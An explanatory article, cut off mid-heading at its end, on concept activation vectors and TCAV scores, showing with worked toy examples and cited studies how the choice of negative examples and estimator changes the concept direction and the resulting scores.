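# How the choice of negative examples shapes concept activation vectors

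## How a concept vector is trained and scored

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in a neural network's internal activations that represents a concept people can name, such as "striped". Researchers use CAVs to find out whether a concept matters to a network's predictions, for instance whether a photo classifier relies on stripes when it labels a picture "zebra". A common older interpretability tool, the saliency map, marks the pixels to which a prediction is most sensitive. It can highlight a zebra's flank, but the viewer still has to guess, for each new picture, whether the stripes, the colour or the outline mattered.

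Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed CAVs as a way around both limits, along with a scoring procedure called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). They presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2018, and later papers mostly cite it under that year. The analyst does not retrain the network, and defines the concept by supplying examples of it. The concept need not be one of the network's class labels. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, call TCAV a foundational framework for later concept-based explanation and apply it to photographs, tables, text and models that combine images with language.

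### The two sets and the classifier

A network processes an image in layers. Each layer turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. To train a CAV, an analyst picks one layer and splits the network there. The part before the split, *f*, turns an image *x* into activations *f*(*x*). The part after the split turns those activations into a score for each class. The zebra score, *h*, is a single number that the network has not yet converted into a probability.

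In an image network, the activations usually form a grid with many channels at each position, and the analyst flattens this grid into one list. A 14-by-14 grid with 512 channels gives 100,352 numbers, so each image becomes a point in a space with that many dimensions. The analyst hopes that striped images lie off in a consistent direction in that space.

To find the direction, the analyst collects two sets of examples. The positive set shows the concept, such as stripes on cloth, walls and awnings. This set can be small. For the dumbbell class, Kim and colleagues used only 30 search-engine pictures per concept, and Wenkmann and Garreau report an average of about 50 examples per concept in Broden, a widely used collection of labelled concept images. The negative set contains the examples that the striped ones must be distinguished from. In the simplest version of the method, these are randomly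 chosen photographs.

The analyst then runs both sets through *f* and trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups of activations apart. Such a classifier consists of a list of weights *v*, one per activation, and an intercept *b*. It assigns a list of activations *a* to the "striped" side when

*a* · *v* + *b* > 0,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The points at which the sum is exactly zero form a flat boundary (a hyperplane), and *v* is the normal to that boundary, meaning the vector at right angles to it. Pointed towards the striped side, *v* is the CAV. A step along *v* raises the classifier's sum faster than a step of the same length in any other direction, while a step parallel to the boundary leaves the sum unchanged.

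Several kinds of linear classifier can be used to train a concept vector. The original code defaults to a linear support vector machine, which fits a boundary with a wide margin on either side. Logistic regression is a common alternative, and some researchers skip the classifier and subtract one set's average activations from the other's. Wenkmann and Garreau found the resulting vectors very similar across methods.

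These classifiers rarely separate the examples perfectly, and their accuracy is usually 80 to 95%, according to *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024). Kim and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out images and used it as a rough guide to where in a network a concept becomes available. Colours were easy to separate at every layer, whereas accuracy for objects rose in the higher layers. But an accurate classifier shows only that the activations carry information about stripes. The zebra score might hardly depend on that information, so the analyst has to use the rest of the network to check.

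### Conceptual sensitivity and the TCAV score

Take one zebra photograph. Shift its activations by a tiny step *ε* along the CAV, pass the shifted activations through the remaining layers, and see how much the zebra score changes. The change divided by the size of the step, as the step shrinks towards zero, is the conceptual sensitivity:

*S*(*x*) = lim [*h*(*f*(*x*) + *εv*) − *h*(*f*(*x*))] / *ε* = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

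On the right, ∇*h* is the gradient, the list of rates at which the zebra score changes with each activation. Kim and colleagues scale *v* to length one so that the size of the classifier's weights doesn't affect the result. A small push in the "striped" direction raises the zebra score for that photograph if *S*(*x*) is positive and lowers it if *S*(*x*) is negative.

Only one of the product's two factors, *v*, depends on the example sets. The other, the gradient, depends on the network, the layer and the zebra photograph, so the negative examples can affect the final number only through *v*.

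Sensitivity is calculated for a single image. To describe the whole class, the analyst calculates it for many zebra photographs. The TCAV score is the fraction of those photographs with positive sensitivity. If 80 of 100 have positive sensitivity, the score is 0.8.

*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) interprets a score near 1 as a mainly positive influence of the concept on the class, a score near 0.5 as neutral and a score near 0 as mainly negative. A score near 0 is slightly ambiguous, because an image with a sensitivity of exactly zero counts the same as one with a negative sensitivity. A score near 0.5 is also ambiguous, because half the zebras could respond strongly in favour of stripes and half strongly against, or all of them could have sensitivities close to zero with mixed signs. The score of 0.8 means only that the local slope is positive in 80 of the photographs. It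 does not mean that stripes account for 80% of the prediction, or that 80 zebras would lose their label if someone painted out their stripes.

Kim and colleagues tested whether TCAV scores reflect what a network uses in a case where they had an approximate answer to compare with. They made a dataset of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and trained four networks on it, each with a different share of the captions replaced by random words. A network that depends on captions does badly without them, so accuracy on caption-free pictures indicated which cue each network used. For cabs, this accuracy suggested that all four networks relied more on the image than the caption, and the TCAV scores agreed. For cucumbers, caption-free accuracy rose with the share of random captions, and so did the TCAV score for the image concept. This is good evidence that TCAV scores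 can show which of two very different cues a network uses. However, a printed word and a cucumber are much easier to tell apart than stripes and zigzags, and the test used few classes and few networks.

### A score made of signs

The TCAV score uses only the sign of each sensitivity. Kim and colleagues acknowledged this and added that one could use a measure that includes the size. This matters a lot for understanding what happens when a CAV changes, as a toy case shows.

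In a hypothetical example, a layer has two activations, and 100 zebra photographs have gradients of three kinds. CAV A is the vector (0.60, 0.80). Rotating A by roughly 20 degrees in one direction gives CAV B, and rotating it by roughly 20 degrees in the other gives CAV C.

| Zebra photographs | Gradient | Sensitivity with A (0.60, 0.80) | Sensitivity with B (0.28, 0.96) | Sensitivity with C (0.84, 0.54) |
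|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | (2, 1) | 2.00 | 1.52 | 2.22 |
| 50 | (2, −1) | 0.40 | −0.40 | 1.14 |
| 20 | (−2, −1) | −2.00 | −1.52 | −2.22 |
| **TCAV score** | | **0.8** | **0.3** | **0.8** |
| **Mean sensitivity** | | **0.40** | **−0.05** | **0.79** |

Turning A towards B lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.3, which would change a reader's conclusion from "stripes help" to "stripes hurt". The score drops because the 50 photographs in the middle row have small positive sensitivities with A, and a modest rotation towards B makes them all negative. Turning A by the same amount towards C leaves the score at 0.8, even though the average sensitivity nearly doubles.

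Wenkmann and Garreau call images with sensitivities at or near zero "borderline points". The number of borderline points in a class depends on the network, the layer and the concept, and it can't be inferred from the score. Two analyses can both report 0.8 even though almost any small change to the vector would leave one score about the same and make the other drop sharply.

In the last layers of some networks, a TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, ran TCAV on networks that detect skin cancer. In two of their architectures, only an averaging step and a linear read-out follow the layer they studied, so the gradient is the same for every image. The directional derivative along the CAV therefore has the same sign for every image, and the score is exactly 0 or 1, depending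 on whether the CAV is less than 90 degrees from the read-out weights. When Rahman and colleagues used the default settings of Captum, a software library for interpreting networks, 95.8% of the TCAV scores were exactly 0 or 1. In such a layer, a CAV can rotate through a wide angle without changing the score, and then one more degree can change it from 1 to 0.

Captum's *TCAV NLP* tutorial offers a choice between scoring by the signs of the sensitivities and scoring by their magnitudes. The ordinary score counts each image as 0 or 1, depending on the sign of its sensitivity *S*. Schnoor and colleagues replace that value with Φ(*αS*), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and *α* sets how steep it is. An image with a sensitivity near zero then contributes about one half, and as *α* grows the result approaches the ordinary score. In the toy case, a graded score would soften the drop at B and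 could reflect the difference between A and C. It would still change whenever *v* changed, so it does not settle which *v* the analyst should have used.

### What counts as a negative

Kim and colleagues said little about what the negative set should contain. Their instructions give one example, "a set of random photos". They are even less specific on the page for their published code, where they write that the method needs a few examples of female and "something not female" to learn a gender concept. To guard against chance results, they retrained the CAV against many random batches and tested whether the scores differed consistently from 0.5. They also described relative CAVs, whose negatives are examples of other concepts, and used them in many of their experiments, including the one on stripes and zebras.

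Later authors filled in the definition in different ways. Wenkmann and Garreau draw their negatives uniformly from the network's training set. Nicolson and colleagues specify randomly sampled images of the kind the network normally handles. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, allow arbitrary inputs that lack the concept, or plain noise, and use pure Gaussian noise in some of their experiments. A uniform draw from a training set can include striped things, while inputs chosen to lack the concept exclude them by definition, and Gaussian noise contains no photographs. An analyst could follow any of these recipes and call the result the "striped" CAV.

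A CAV is named after its positive examples alone. Nicolson and colleagues point out that this assumes the label completely and accurately describes what the vector encodes. A small demonstration by Kim and colleagues shows how that assumption can fail. They trained a CAV on pictures of chief executives and used it to sort photographs of stripes by how closely their activations aligned with it. The top three were pinstripes, so the "CEO" vector had encoded something about cloth, presumably because chief executives wear suits and ties.

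Anyone who looks through the CEO pictures can at least guess where the pinstripes came from. The concept vector's name gives no such clue about the negatives, and many papers say little more about them than that they were random. Schnoor and colleagues call the choice of non-concept data "rather arbitrary" and say that earlier work had largely overlooked its influence on CAVs.

Suppose two analysts study the same layer of the same network, using the same 50 striped pictures and 100 zebra pictures. One uses random photographs as negatives, and the other uses dotted and zigzagged textures. Both label the resulting vector "striped". Their gradients are identical, so any disagreement between their scores comes from the two vectors, which differ because of the negatives. This raises the question of what a concept vector means when only the negatives change.

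## How the negative set enters the direction

The usual ways of computing a CAV all subtract a summary of the negatives from a summary of the concept images, but they use different summaries. Some methods use only the average of the negatives' activations. Others also use how those activations vary together, and a support vector machine can use only the negatives closest to the concept images. Two methods applied to the same images can therefore lead to different conclusions about whether stripes raise the zebra score.

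### Subtracting one average from another

The difference-of-means CAV, which is the positive set's average activations minus the negative set's, is the easiest to analyse. Schnoor and colleagues treat both sets as random draws. Suppose the concept images come from a population whose activations have mean μ₊ and covariance Σ₊, and the negatives from one with mean μ₋ and covariance Σ₋. (A covariance matrix lists how much each activation varies and how strongly each pair of activations varies together.) With *n*₊ concept images and *n*₋ negatives, the vector *v* has

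expected value μ₊ − μ₋ and covariance Σ₊/*n*₊ + Σ₋/*n*₋.

The covariance of *v* measures how much it varies from one draw to the next, and it shrinks as the sets grow. The expected value doesn't depend on sample size. Going from 50 negatives to 50,000 from the same pool therefore makes the vector more stable, but it still depends on that pool's mean, μ₋. If the concept images stay fixed and their average activation is *x̄*, the CAV approaches the limit direction *x̄* − μ₋ as more negatives are drawn from the pool.

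A constructed example, with a layer tidier than any real one, shows how much μ₋ can matter. The layer has two activations, one that tracks stripes and one that tracks how much a picture looks like an outdoor scene. The concept images have mean (3, 1), so they are very stripy and slightly outdoor. The zebra score has gradient (1, 2), so increasing the outdoor activation by one unit raises the score twice as much as increasing the stripe activation by one unit. This is plausible because people mostly photograph zebras on grassland.

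One analyst uses outdoor photographs without stripes as negatives, with mean (0, 3). Subtracting this from the striped mean gives the CAV (3, 1) − (0, 3) = (3, −2). With the gradient (1, 2), the conceptual sensitivity is 1 × 3 + 2 × (−2) = −1. Another analyst uses negatives with mean (0, 0), so the CAV is (3, 1) and the sensitivity is 3 + 2 = +5. If every zebra photograph had this gradient, the TCAV score would be 0 for the first analyst and 1 for the second, even though both used the same network and the same striped images. Scaling the CAVs to length one changes the sensitivities to about −0.28 and +1.58 but does not change their signs.

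The −2 in the first vector is the problem. The striped images are somewhat outdoor, but the negatives are more outdoor, so after the subtraction the vector labelled "striped" also encodes "less outdoor than the negatives".

Before the vectors are scaled to length one, replacing negatives of mean μ_A with negatives of mean μ_B adds ∇*h* · (μ_A − μ_B) to the sensitivity, whatever the concept. In the example, the switch adds (1, 2) · (0, 3) = 6, and it would add 6 for "dotted" or "zigzagged" too. An unlucky negative set can therefore raise or lower the sensitivities for a whole panel of concepts together, and a reader could easily mistake this shift for something the model has learned about zebras.

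### PatternCAV, FastCAV and ridge regression

Several estimators that look different from the difference-of-means CAV give the same direction. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) introduced PatternCAV, which predicts each activation from the label, whereas an ordinary classifier predicts the label from the activations. Let the label *t* be +1 for a concept image and −1 for a negative. For each activation, PatternCAV fits a straight line against *t*, whose slope is the covariance of the activation with *t* divided by the variance of *t*. Because *t* takes only two values, the best line passes through the two group averages, which are two units of *t* apart, so the slope is half the difference between the averages. Stacking the slopes for all the activations gives half the difference-of-means CAV.

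FastCAV, from Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, starts by pooling the two sets. The analyst computes the average of all the activations together and takes the vector from that average to the concept's average. If *z̄* is the average negative, then

*x̄* − (*n*₊*x̄* + *n*₋*z̄*)/(*n*₊ + *n*₋) = [*n*₋/(*n*₊ + *n*₋)] (*x̄* − *z̄*).

With sets of equal size, the factor in square brackets is one half. Schnoor and colleagues point out that FastCAV and PatternCAV are therefore rescaled versions of each other, and they produce identical TCAV scores because TCAV uses only the direction. Schmalwasser and colleagues describe their vector as the normalised mean of the concept examples, but the negatives matter exactly as much as in a difference of means, because they help to set the average from which the vector starts. FastCAV's advantage is speed, as it was on average 46 times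 faster than training a support vector machine.

Ridge regression takes one more step. It fits the ±1 labels by least squares and adds a penalty, λ times the squared length of *v*, that keeps the weights small. Up to constants, the solution is

*v* ∝ (*M* + λ*I*)⁻¹ (sum of concept activations − sum of negative activations),

where *M* collects the products of the activations averaged over all images and *I* is the identity matrix. When λ is much larger than the entries of *M*, the inverse does little more than divide everything by λ. What remains is the difference between the two sums, and with equally large sets this is proportional to the difference of means. Schnoor and colleagues confirmed on synthetic data that the error rate of ridge regression approaches that of the other two methods as λ grows.

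This version needs equal numbers of concept images and negatives because it fits no intercept. With ten negatives for each concept image, the difference between the sums is proportional to *x̄* − 10*z̄*, and the outdoor negatives in the example would give (3, −29) instead of (3, −2). Fitting an unpenalised intercept avoids this because the intercept effectively centres the data.

When λ is small, the inverse mixes the activations according to how they vary together, as well as rescaling them. The estimator then moves towards Fisher's linear discriminant, which multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance within the groups. As a result, two negative sets with the same mean can give different vectors.

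### Logistic regression with very many negatives

Logistic regression models the probability that an image with activations *a* belongs to the positive set as

*p*(*a*) = 1/(1 + exp(−α − β · *a*)),

and the weight vector β becomes the CAV. In general no formula gives β directly. But Owen (2007), in *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, worked out what happens when one class stays fixed while the other grows without bound. Owen had fraud and drug discovery in mind, where the interesting cases are rare. Wenkmann and Garreau apply the result to CAVs because labelled concept images are scarce, whereas an analyst can draw random images almost without limit.

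The derivation is short. Write *xᵢ* for the activations of the *n* concept images and *zⱼ* for those of the *N* negatives. At the best fit without a penalty, the derivatives of the likelihood are zero, which gives two conditions:

Σᵢ (1 − *p*(*xᵢ*)) = Σⱼ *p*(*zⱼ*)

Σᵢ (1 − *p*(*xᵢ*)) *xᵢ* = Σⱼ *p*(*zⱼ*) *zⱼ*

As the negatives come to outnumber the concept images, the intercept α falls roughly like −log *N*, and the fitted probability becomes tiny for every image, concept images included. The left-hand sides then approach *n* and *n* times *x̄*. On the right, a tiny *p*(*zⱼ*) is almost exactly exp(α + β · *zⱼ*). Dividing the lower condition by the upper one cancels both *n* and α, and leaves

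*x̄* = E[*z* exp(β · *z*)] / E[exp(β · *z*)],

where E means the average over the whole pool of negatives. In words, give each negative a weight of exp(β · *z*). The limit direction is the β whose weights move the average of the negatives onto the average of the concept images.

Suppose a layer has only one activation, which is 0 for 90% of the negatives and 2 for the remaining 10%, and the concept's mean is 1. The reweighted average is 1 only if the two groups have equal total weight, so 0.1 × exp(2β) must equal 0.9, and β is about 1.1. If only 1% of the negatives have the value 2, β is about 2.3. In a layer with many activations, changing β like this for some activations but not others changes the vector's direction.

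In the formula, the concept images enter only through their mean, whereas every feature of the negative distribution can affect β. To test how well this holds in finite data, Owen used 29,812 chemical compounds, of which 608 were active against a drug target. Replacing all 608 active compounds with a single point at their average gave fitted scores that correlated with the originals at above 0.999. In this regime, an analyst who carefully curates 50 striped pictures but takes the negatives from whatever folder is at hand has put the effort into the set that affects the direction only through its average.

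How many negatives count as "very many" depends on the problem. In Owen's simplest test, with normally distributed negatives and one concept point, the fitted coefficient approaches 1 as the number of negatives grows. It was 1.57 with 10 negatives, 1.07 with 100 and 1.01 with 1,000. That test used a single activation, and a layer with thousands of activations will probably need far more negatives.

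Glasserman and Li (2021), in *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance*, proved the same limit for a broad family of classifiers that includes logistic regression. They showed that the limiting β is the best possible detector for one particular distribution, the one that is hardest to tell apart from the negatives, as measured by relative entropy, among all distributions with mean *x̄*. So the CAV is the best vector for detecting striped images that resemble the negatives as closely as their average allows, even if the real ones vary differently. Other loss functions, including the one behind AdaBoost, retain some information about the spread of the concept images as well as their mean.

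### When the negatives' correlations reverse the sign

If the negatives follow a Gaussian distribution, the condition has an exact solution. Reweighting a Gaussian with mean μ₋ and covariance Σ₋ by exp(β · *z*) gives another Gaussian with the same covariance and with mean μ₋ + Σ₋β. Setting this mean equal to *x̄* gives

β = Σ₋⁻¹(*x̄* − μ₋).

This direction is the difference of means multiplied by the inverse of the negatives' covariance. The formula holds for any distribution of the concept images. Even without extreme imbalance, ordinary logistic regression estimates a vector of the same form when both groups are Gaussian with a shared covariance.

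Return to the two-activation layer and keep the negatives' mean at (0, 0). If both activations have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, Σ₋ is the identity and the logistic limit is again (3, 1). Now suppose that stripes and outdoor scenes tend to occur together among the negatives, with a correlation of 0.8, while the mean and the variances stay as they were. Then

β = (1/0.36) × (3 − 0.8 × 1, 1 − 0.8 × 3) ≈ (6.11, −3.89),

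and the sensitivity is 6.11 − 7.78, or about −1.67. Here are all the cases so far, again with constructed numbers:

| Negatives | Estimator | CAV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (0, 3) | Difference of means | (3, −2) | −1 |
| Mean (0, 0) | Difference of means | (3, 1) | +5 |
| Mean (0, 0), variances 1, correlation 0 | Logistic limit | (3, 1) | +5 |
| Mean (0, 0), variances 1, correlation 0.8 | Difference of means | (3, 1) | +5 |
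| Mean (0, 0), variances 1, correlation 0.8 | Logistic limit | (6.11, −3.89) | −1.67 |

The bottom two rows use identical images. Among these negatives, a picture with a stripe value of 3 would typically have an outdoor value of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. The concept images have an outdoor value of only 1, which is higher than the average for the negatives but lower than expected for a negative with that many stripes. The means alone do not reveal this shortfall, but logistic regression uses it to separate the two sets and so gives outdoor a negative weight. In this layer, the sensitivity turns negative once the correlation exceeds 5/7, or about 0.71.

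Photographs from a random pool probably form clusters rather than one Gaussian cloud. Owen also covers mixtures of Gaussians, in which each cluster's weight is its share of the pool multiplied by an exponential factor that grows the further the cluster lies along β. A cluster that makes up 1% of the negatives can therefore have a large influence if it lies on the concept's side.

### Where the limit fails, and what a penalty changes

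Owen's limit exists only if the negatives surround the concept's mean, *x̄*, meaning that some fixed share of them lies beyond it in every direction. In Owen's example, the negatives are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two concept points are 0.5 and 2. The concept points average 1.25, which no reweighting of the negatives can match. The fitted coefficient grew from 2.85 with ten negatives to 9.54 with 100,000, with no sign of levelling off. A concept more extreme than anything in the pool would have the same effect. Very heavy tails have the opposite effect and shrink β to zero.

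Wenkmann and Garreau argue that neither problem is common, because activations are usually bounded and the surrounding condition generally holds in practice. They illustrate the condition with a figure showing the first two principal components of the activations in a small network that predicts income. This is weak evidence that the condition holds in a layer with 100,352 activations, because a point can lie in the middle of a cloud of points in two dimensions and well outside it in a third.

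When a layer has far more activations than the analyst has images, a flat boundary can almost always separate the concept images from the negatives perfectly. Logistic regression without a penalty then has no finite solution, and the covariance matrix estimated from so few negatives has no inverse. The direction the code returns therefore depends on the penalty.

Wenkmann and Garreau derive the limit for logistic regression with a penalty of (λ/2) times the squared length of β. The reweighted average of the negatives no longer has to reach *x̄*. It stops short by (λ/*n*)β. For Gaussian negatives this implies

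β = (Σ₋ + (λ/*n*)*I*)⁻¹ (*x̄* − μ₋).

When λ is small, the result matches the earlier formula. As λ grows, it outweighs Σ₋ and the direction approaches the difference of means. In the example with correlation 0.8, the sensitivity becomes positive again once λ/*n* exceeds 0.12, or λ exceeds 6 with 50 concept images. Changing λ, a setting few papers would mention, can therefore reverse the sign of the sensitivity even when the images are the same.

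The effect of imbalance also depends on whether the analyst sums or averages the loss over the images. This difference can reconcile Wenkmann and Garreau's finite limit with a result cited by Glasserman and Li, in which penalised coefficients shrink to zero as the imbalance grows. Wenkmann and Garreau sum the logistic loss and hold λ fixed, so the *n* concept images keep their influence relative to the penalty. If the analyst averages the loss instead, each concept image counts for less as the number of negatives grows, and the penalty eventually dominates. The vector then shrinks towards zero, but its direction approaches the difference of means, and TCAV uses only the direction.

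### Support vector machines and the nearest negatives

A support vector machine penalises an example only if it falls on the wrong side of the boundary or within a margin around the boundary. A negative well beyond the margin adds nothing to the loss, so the analyst could move it a little or delete it without changing the vector.

The weight vector of a support vector machine is a weighted sum of the concept activations minus a weighted sum of the negative activations. The weights in these sums are never negative, are zero for every example beyond the margin, and have the same total in both. So the CAV is a difference between two weighted averages, each covering only the examples at or inside the margin, which are called support vectors.

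Suppose, in the constructed layer, that all the concept images sit at (3, 1), half the negatives sit at (0, 0) and half at (0, 3), and the support vector machine allows no margin violations. On the line between the two groups of negatives, the point nearest to the concept is (0, 1), so the machine returns a vector in the direction (3, 0), with a sensitivity of +3. If 99% of the negatives sit at (0, 3) and the rest stay at (0, 0), the machine returns the same vector, because both groups are still there. The difference of means changes from (3, −0.5) to (3, −1.97), and its sensitivity from +2 to −0.94. Adding a thousand more negatives at (−5, 3), far from the concept images, would also change only the difference of means. With a support vector machine, then, which kinds of picture lie near the concept can matter more than how common they are.

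This contrast is less sharp in real layers. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained support vector machines to separate 50 concept images from 50 random ones, for 40 concepts, in a late layer of seven networks. Between 79% and 99.7% of the random images were support vectors, depending on the network. With 100 images in a space of 100,000 dimensions or more, hardly any image lies farther from the boundary than the nearest ones, so the nearest negatives include nearly all of them, although they need not carry equal weight.

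This helps to explain why the support vector machine and FastCAV agree as well as they do. In the main comparison by Schmalwasser and colleagues, the cosine between the two methods' vectors averaged between 0.81 and 0.90, depending on the network, which is far above chance for vectors with so many entries. These cosines correspond to angles of roughly 26 to 36 degrees, wider than the rotation that overturned the toy TCAV score in the previous section. Still, the two methods' scores followed the same broad trends in the plotted cases, including "striped" for zebras and "red" for fire engines.

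The methods occasionally differ widely in accuracy. In one layer of a vision transformer, the support vector machine separated a concept from random images with 95% accuracy, while FastCAV managed 55%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The gap exceeded 25 percentage points for 2.8% of the vectors, and FastCAV was more accurate in over half of those cases. Schmalwasser and colleagues suspect that FastCAV fails where the two means are close together compared with the spread of the images, so that separating the groups depends mostly on their shape.

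### Detecting a concept and pointing towards it

Using the covariance improves detection, but TCAV uses the CAV as a direction to move in. Pahde and colleagues argue that this use requires a different vector. Drawing on work in neuroimaging, they separate the signal, which is what changes in the activations when the concept is present, from distractors, which are everything else that varies. A classifier's weights depend on both. If two activations share a distractor and only one of them carries the concept, subtracting the other cancels the distractor and improves the classification. The classifier therefore gives the second activation a negative weight, even though the concept has no effect on it.

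Pahde and colleagues simulated points in two dimensions. The concept shifted the points along the horizontal axis, and the noise ran along a line that they rotated. PatternCAV stayed aligned with the horizontal axis, while the classifier's vector turned away from it because this reduced the spread of the points along the vector. The units of the activations also affected the classifier's vector. When they multiplied the horizontal activation by 1,000, the true shift grew by the same factor, but the classifier's weight on that activation shrank.

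The tests on trained networks used three datasets in which the concept could be added or removed. One had timestamps added to some photographs of skin lesions, another had some X-rays of hands brightened, and the third had body parts swapped on synthetic birds. The difference in activations between two versions of the same image gave a true direction for comparison. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, and on all three datasets, PatternCAV was closer to the true direction than the vector from a support vector machine, although the support vector machine separated the images better.

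This is good evidence that high accuracy does not guarantee that a CAV points the right way. It is weaker evidence for using a difference of means with arbitrary negatives. In these experiments, the images with and without the concept came from the same dataset, so most of what the two sets had in common cancelled in the subtraction. Striped textures and random holiday photographs differ in many ways besides stripes, and PatternCAV includes all those differences in its vector. With the outdoor negatives from the constructed example, it returns (3, −2), as any difference of means would.

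The covariance can even help in such a case. Suppose those negatives still have mean (0, 3) and uncorrelated activations, but their variance is 9 for outdoor and 1 for stripes. The logistic limit divides each difference by the corresponding variance and gives (3, −0.22). Its sensitivity is +2.56, compared with −1 for the difference of means. In the earlier case with correlated negatives, the logistic limit gave the negative sensitivity, so an analyst can't tell which estimator to distrust without knowing what the negatives contain.

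## What a pool of random images contains

In published work, "random" negatives can be everyday photographs, a sample of the network's own training data, or pure noise. With any of these pools, the "striped" vector will also encode any other differences between the striped pictures and the pool.

### Photographs, training data and noise

Kim and colleagues use the phrase "random photos", which doesn't specify a source. This hardly matters for the two networks they studied most, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Both were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so a random handful of ImageNet photos is also a sample of their training data. Wenkmann and Garreau also use ImageNet in their image experiments, drawing between 10 and 300 negatives at a time from a pool of 1,000 images.

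The choice of negatives matters more when a network has a narrower task. Kim and colleagues also tested a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, using concepts such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels). Suppose an analyst trained the microaneurysm vector against holiday photographs. Only the positives would show retinas, so the classifier could separate the sets perfectly without using any information about blood vessels. Using random retinal photographs as negatives removes that shortcut, which is a good reason to follow Nicolson and colleagues in taking negatives from the kind of image the network normally handles.

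Even negative examples drawn from the training data can be a poor match if the concept examples come from somewhere else. In one of their text experiments, Wenkmann and Garreau use a network that classifies film reviews, and they define concepts by hand-picked lists of positive, negative and neutral adjectives. If the negative examples are whole reviews, as their general procedure implies, they differ from the adjectives in length and grammar as well as in sentiment.

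Noise is the most extreme mismatch. Schnoor and colleagues trained a "blue" vector in ResNet-18, a common image network, using Gaussian noise at the input as the negatives. They were testing whether their theory could predict the distribution of the classifier's outputs, and the predictions matched closely. Noise works for that test, but the vector doesn't isolate how the network represents blue, because it also contains the shift from noise to photographs. That shift enters every concept vector trained against noise. If it is large, the "blue" and "striped" vectors will be nearly parallel.

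### Textures against photographs

Nicolson and colleagues took most of their ImageNet concepts from Broden, particularly textures such as striped, meshed and dotted. Their classifiers for the striped concept were more than 96% accurate in every layer they tested. But texture pictures are often close-ups in which one pattern fills the frame, while an ImageNet photo usually shows an object against a background, so a classifier could score very well by detecting close-ups.

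In a constructed example, a layer has three activations, for stripes, dots and "one pattern fills the frame". Striped close-ups sit at (1, 0, 2), dotted close-ups at (0, 1, 2) and ordinary photographs at (0, 0, 0). The striped CAV trained against the photographs is (1, 0, 2). With the boundary halfway between the two sets, the classifier labels an image "striped" when its dot product with the CAV exceeds 2.5. Striped close-ups score 5 and photographs score 0, so the classifier labels both sets perfectly. Dotted close-ups score 4, so it would label them all striped too. Accuracy on the test set doesn't reflect this error, because the test set contains no dotted close-ups.

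In this layer, the striped and dotted vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8, although stripes and dots have separate axes. Kim and colleagues observe that related concepts often yield vectors far from orthogonal, which they consider natural. Some of that similarity could arise because both concepts are contrasted with photographs.

Colours raise the same problem. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, point out that an analyst can define a colour by patches of it or by coloured objects. In their ImageNet experiments they followed TCAV in using colour patches with added Gaussian noise. Such a patch contains no objects, so it differs from a photograph in much more than colour. Kim and colleagues took the high accuracy for colours at every layer as confirmation that lower layers detect simple features. If their negatives were photographs, the lack of objects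 in the patches could account for part of that accuracy.

Pfau and colleagues also describe taking the positives from the same source as the negatives, by picking the 100 validation images with the most intense red channel. This removes the contrast between patches and photographs, but it can introduce a contrast between classes, because some classes are redder than others. A classifier trained on a set full of fire engines and strawberries would learn to detect those objects. They therefore require the same number of images from each class.

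The clearest objection to mismatched sources comes from work on factory inspection. ACE, an earlier method for finding concepts automatically, cuts pictures of a class into segments, pads each one to a rectangle and enlarges it to full size. It then groups similar segments into concepts and tests each group against complete, unaltered images. In *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)*, Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues (2023) call this comparison "flawed" because it may measure the importance of the padding and resizing instead of the concept. SPACE cuts square patches and tiles each one to fill the frame. It makes the random images the same way, from patches of other classes.

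SPACE was compared with ACE on photographs of cracked and sound concrete, where cracks are the only notable feature and the network was 99.9% accurate. In each of two example runs, SPACE found a single concept, cracks, with a TCAV score of 1.0. ACE gave most of its crack concepts scores close to 0, as if cracks counted against the label "cracked". ACE's result is clearly wrong, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the negatives, since SPACE changed the positives as well. The dataset also has only two classes, and SPACE excludes the class under study from the random pool, so every "random" patch in this test came from sound concrete. The resulting vector points from sound concrete towards cracked concrete, so a high score for "cracked" is hardly surprising.

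### High accuracy without the concept

A classifier can fail to find the concept even when the positive and negative images come from the same source. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) took both sets from Broden. For each of 148 kinds of object, including cars, dogs and buildings, they trained a classifier on 50 images that contained the object and 50 that did not. All 148 training sets were perfectly separable in the layer they used, so accuracy on the training images could not show whether a classifier had found the concept.

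They then trained a second classifier for each object without using any images of the object. For "horse", they went through more horse-free images until they found 50 that the first classifier had wrongly labelled "horse", and used these in place of the horse images. On held-out pictures with and without the real object, the second classifiers averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the first classifiers and 50% for guessing. The two vectors for the same object had an average cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet".

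The cosine similarity between the two vectors probably overstates the problem. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues chose the false positives because they fell on the first classifier's positive side, and this selection pulls the second vector towards the first whatever features are involved. Some false positives may also share parts with the object, as a bus shares wheels with a car. The accuracy is still concerning, because nobody who saw 74% for "horse" could tell that the training set contained no horses.

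Synthetic images that strongly activate the "car" vector showed patches of road and vegetation. The "building" vector often responded to the upper corners of a picture, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect that it was detecting sky. A vector can pick up these features because they are more common in the positive set than in the negative set. If the car-free images were all empty streets, road would no longer help separate the sets.

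### Why the vector for red also encodes "not blue"

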